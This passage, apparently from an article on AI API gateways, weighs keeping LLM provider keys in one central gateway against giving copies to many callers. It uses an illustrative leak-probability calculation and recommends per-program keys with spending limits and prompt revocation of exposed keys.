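Concentrating keys in a gateway makes them a more valuable target, but leaving copies with every caller gives thieves more places to look. Suppose the example company gives a copy of one provider key to each of its 42 callers, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one leaks is

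1 − 0.99⁴² ≈ 34%.

A takeover of the gateway would do more harm than a leaked key, because the attacker could also read prompts and control agents. If a takeover did five times as much harm, the gateway would still be the safer choice as long as its yearly chance of a takeover was below about 7%. The 1% and the factor of five are invented, but the calculation shows that the decision depends on how likely and how harmful a takeover is compared with leaked keys. A gateway that accepts a default key on the public internet is probably not the safer choice. One that runs on a private network and receives security fixes within a day is much more likely to be.

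The comparison also assumes that the scattered copies are all of the same key. A company can instead give each program its own provider key and spending limit, so that a leak exposes only that program's budget and one update cannot compromise everything. For a small company with one provider and a handful of programs, this may work better than a gateway that nobody has time to maintain, but it becomes harder to manage with several providers and dozens of callers. Several of the thefts in the previous section began with a single stolen key, as did LiteLLM's October compromise. A company that adopts a gateway therefore still has to revoke exposed keys promptly, starting with the gateway's own.
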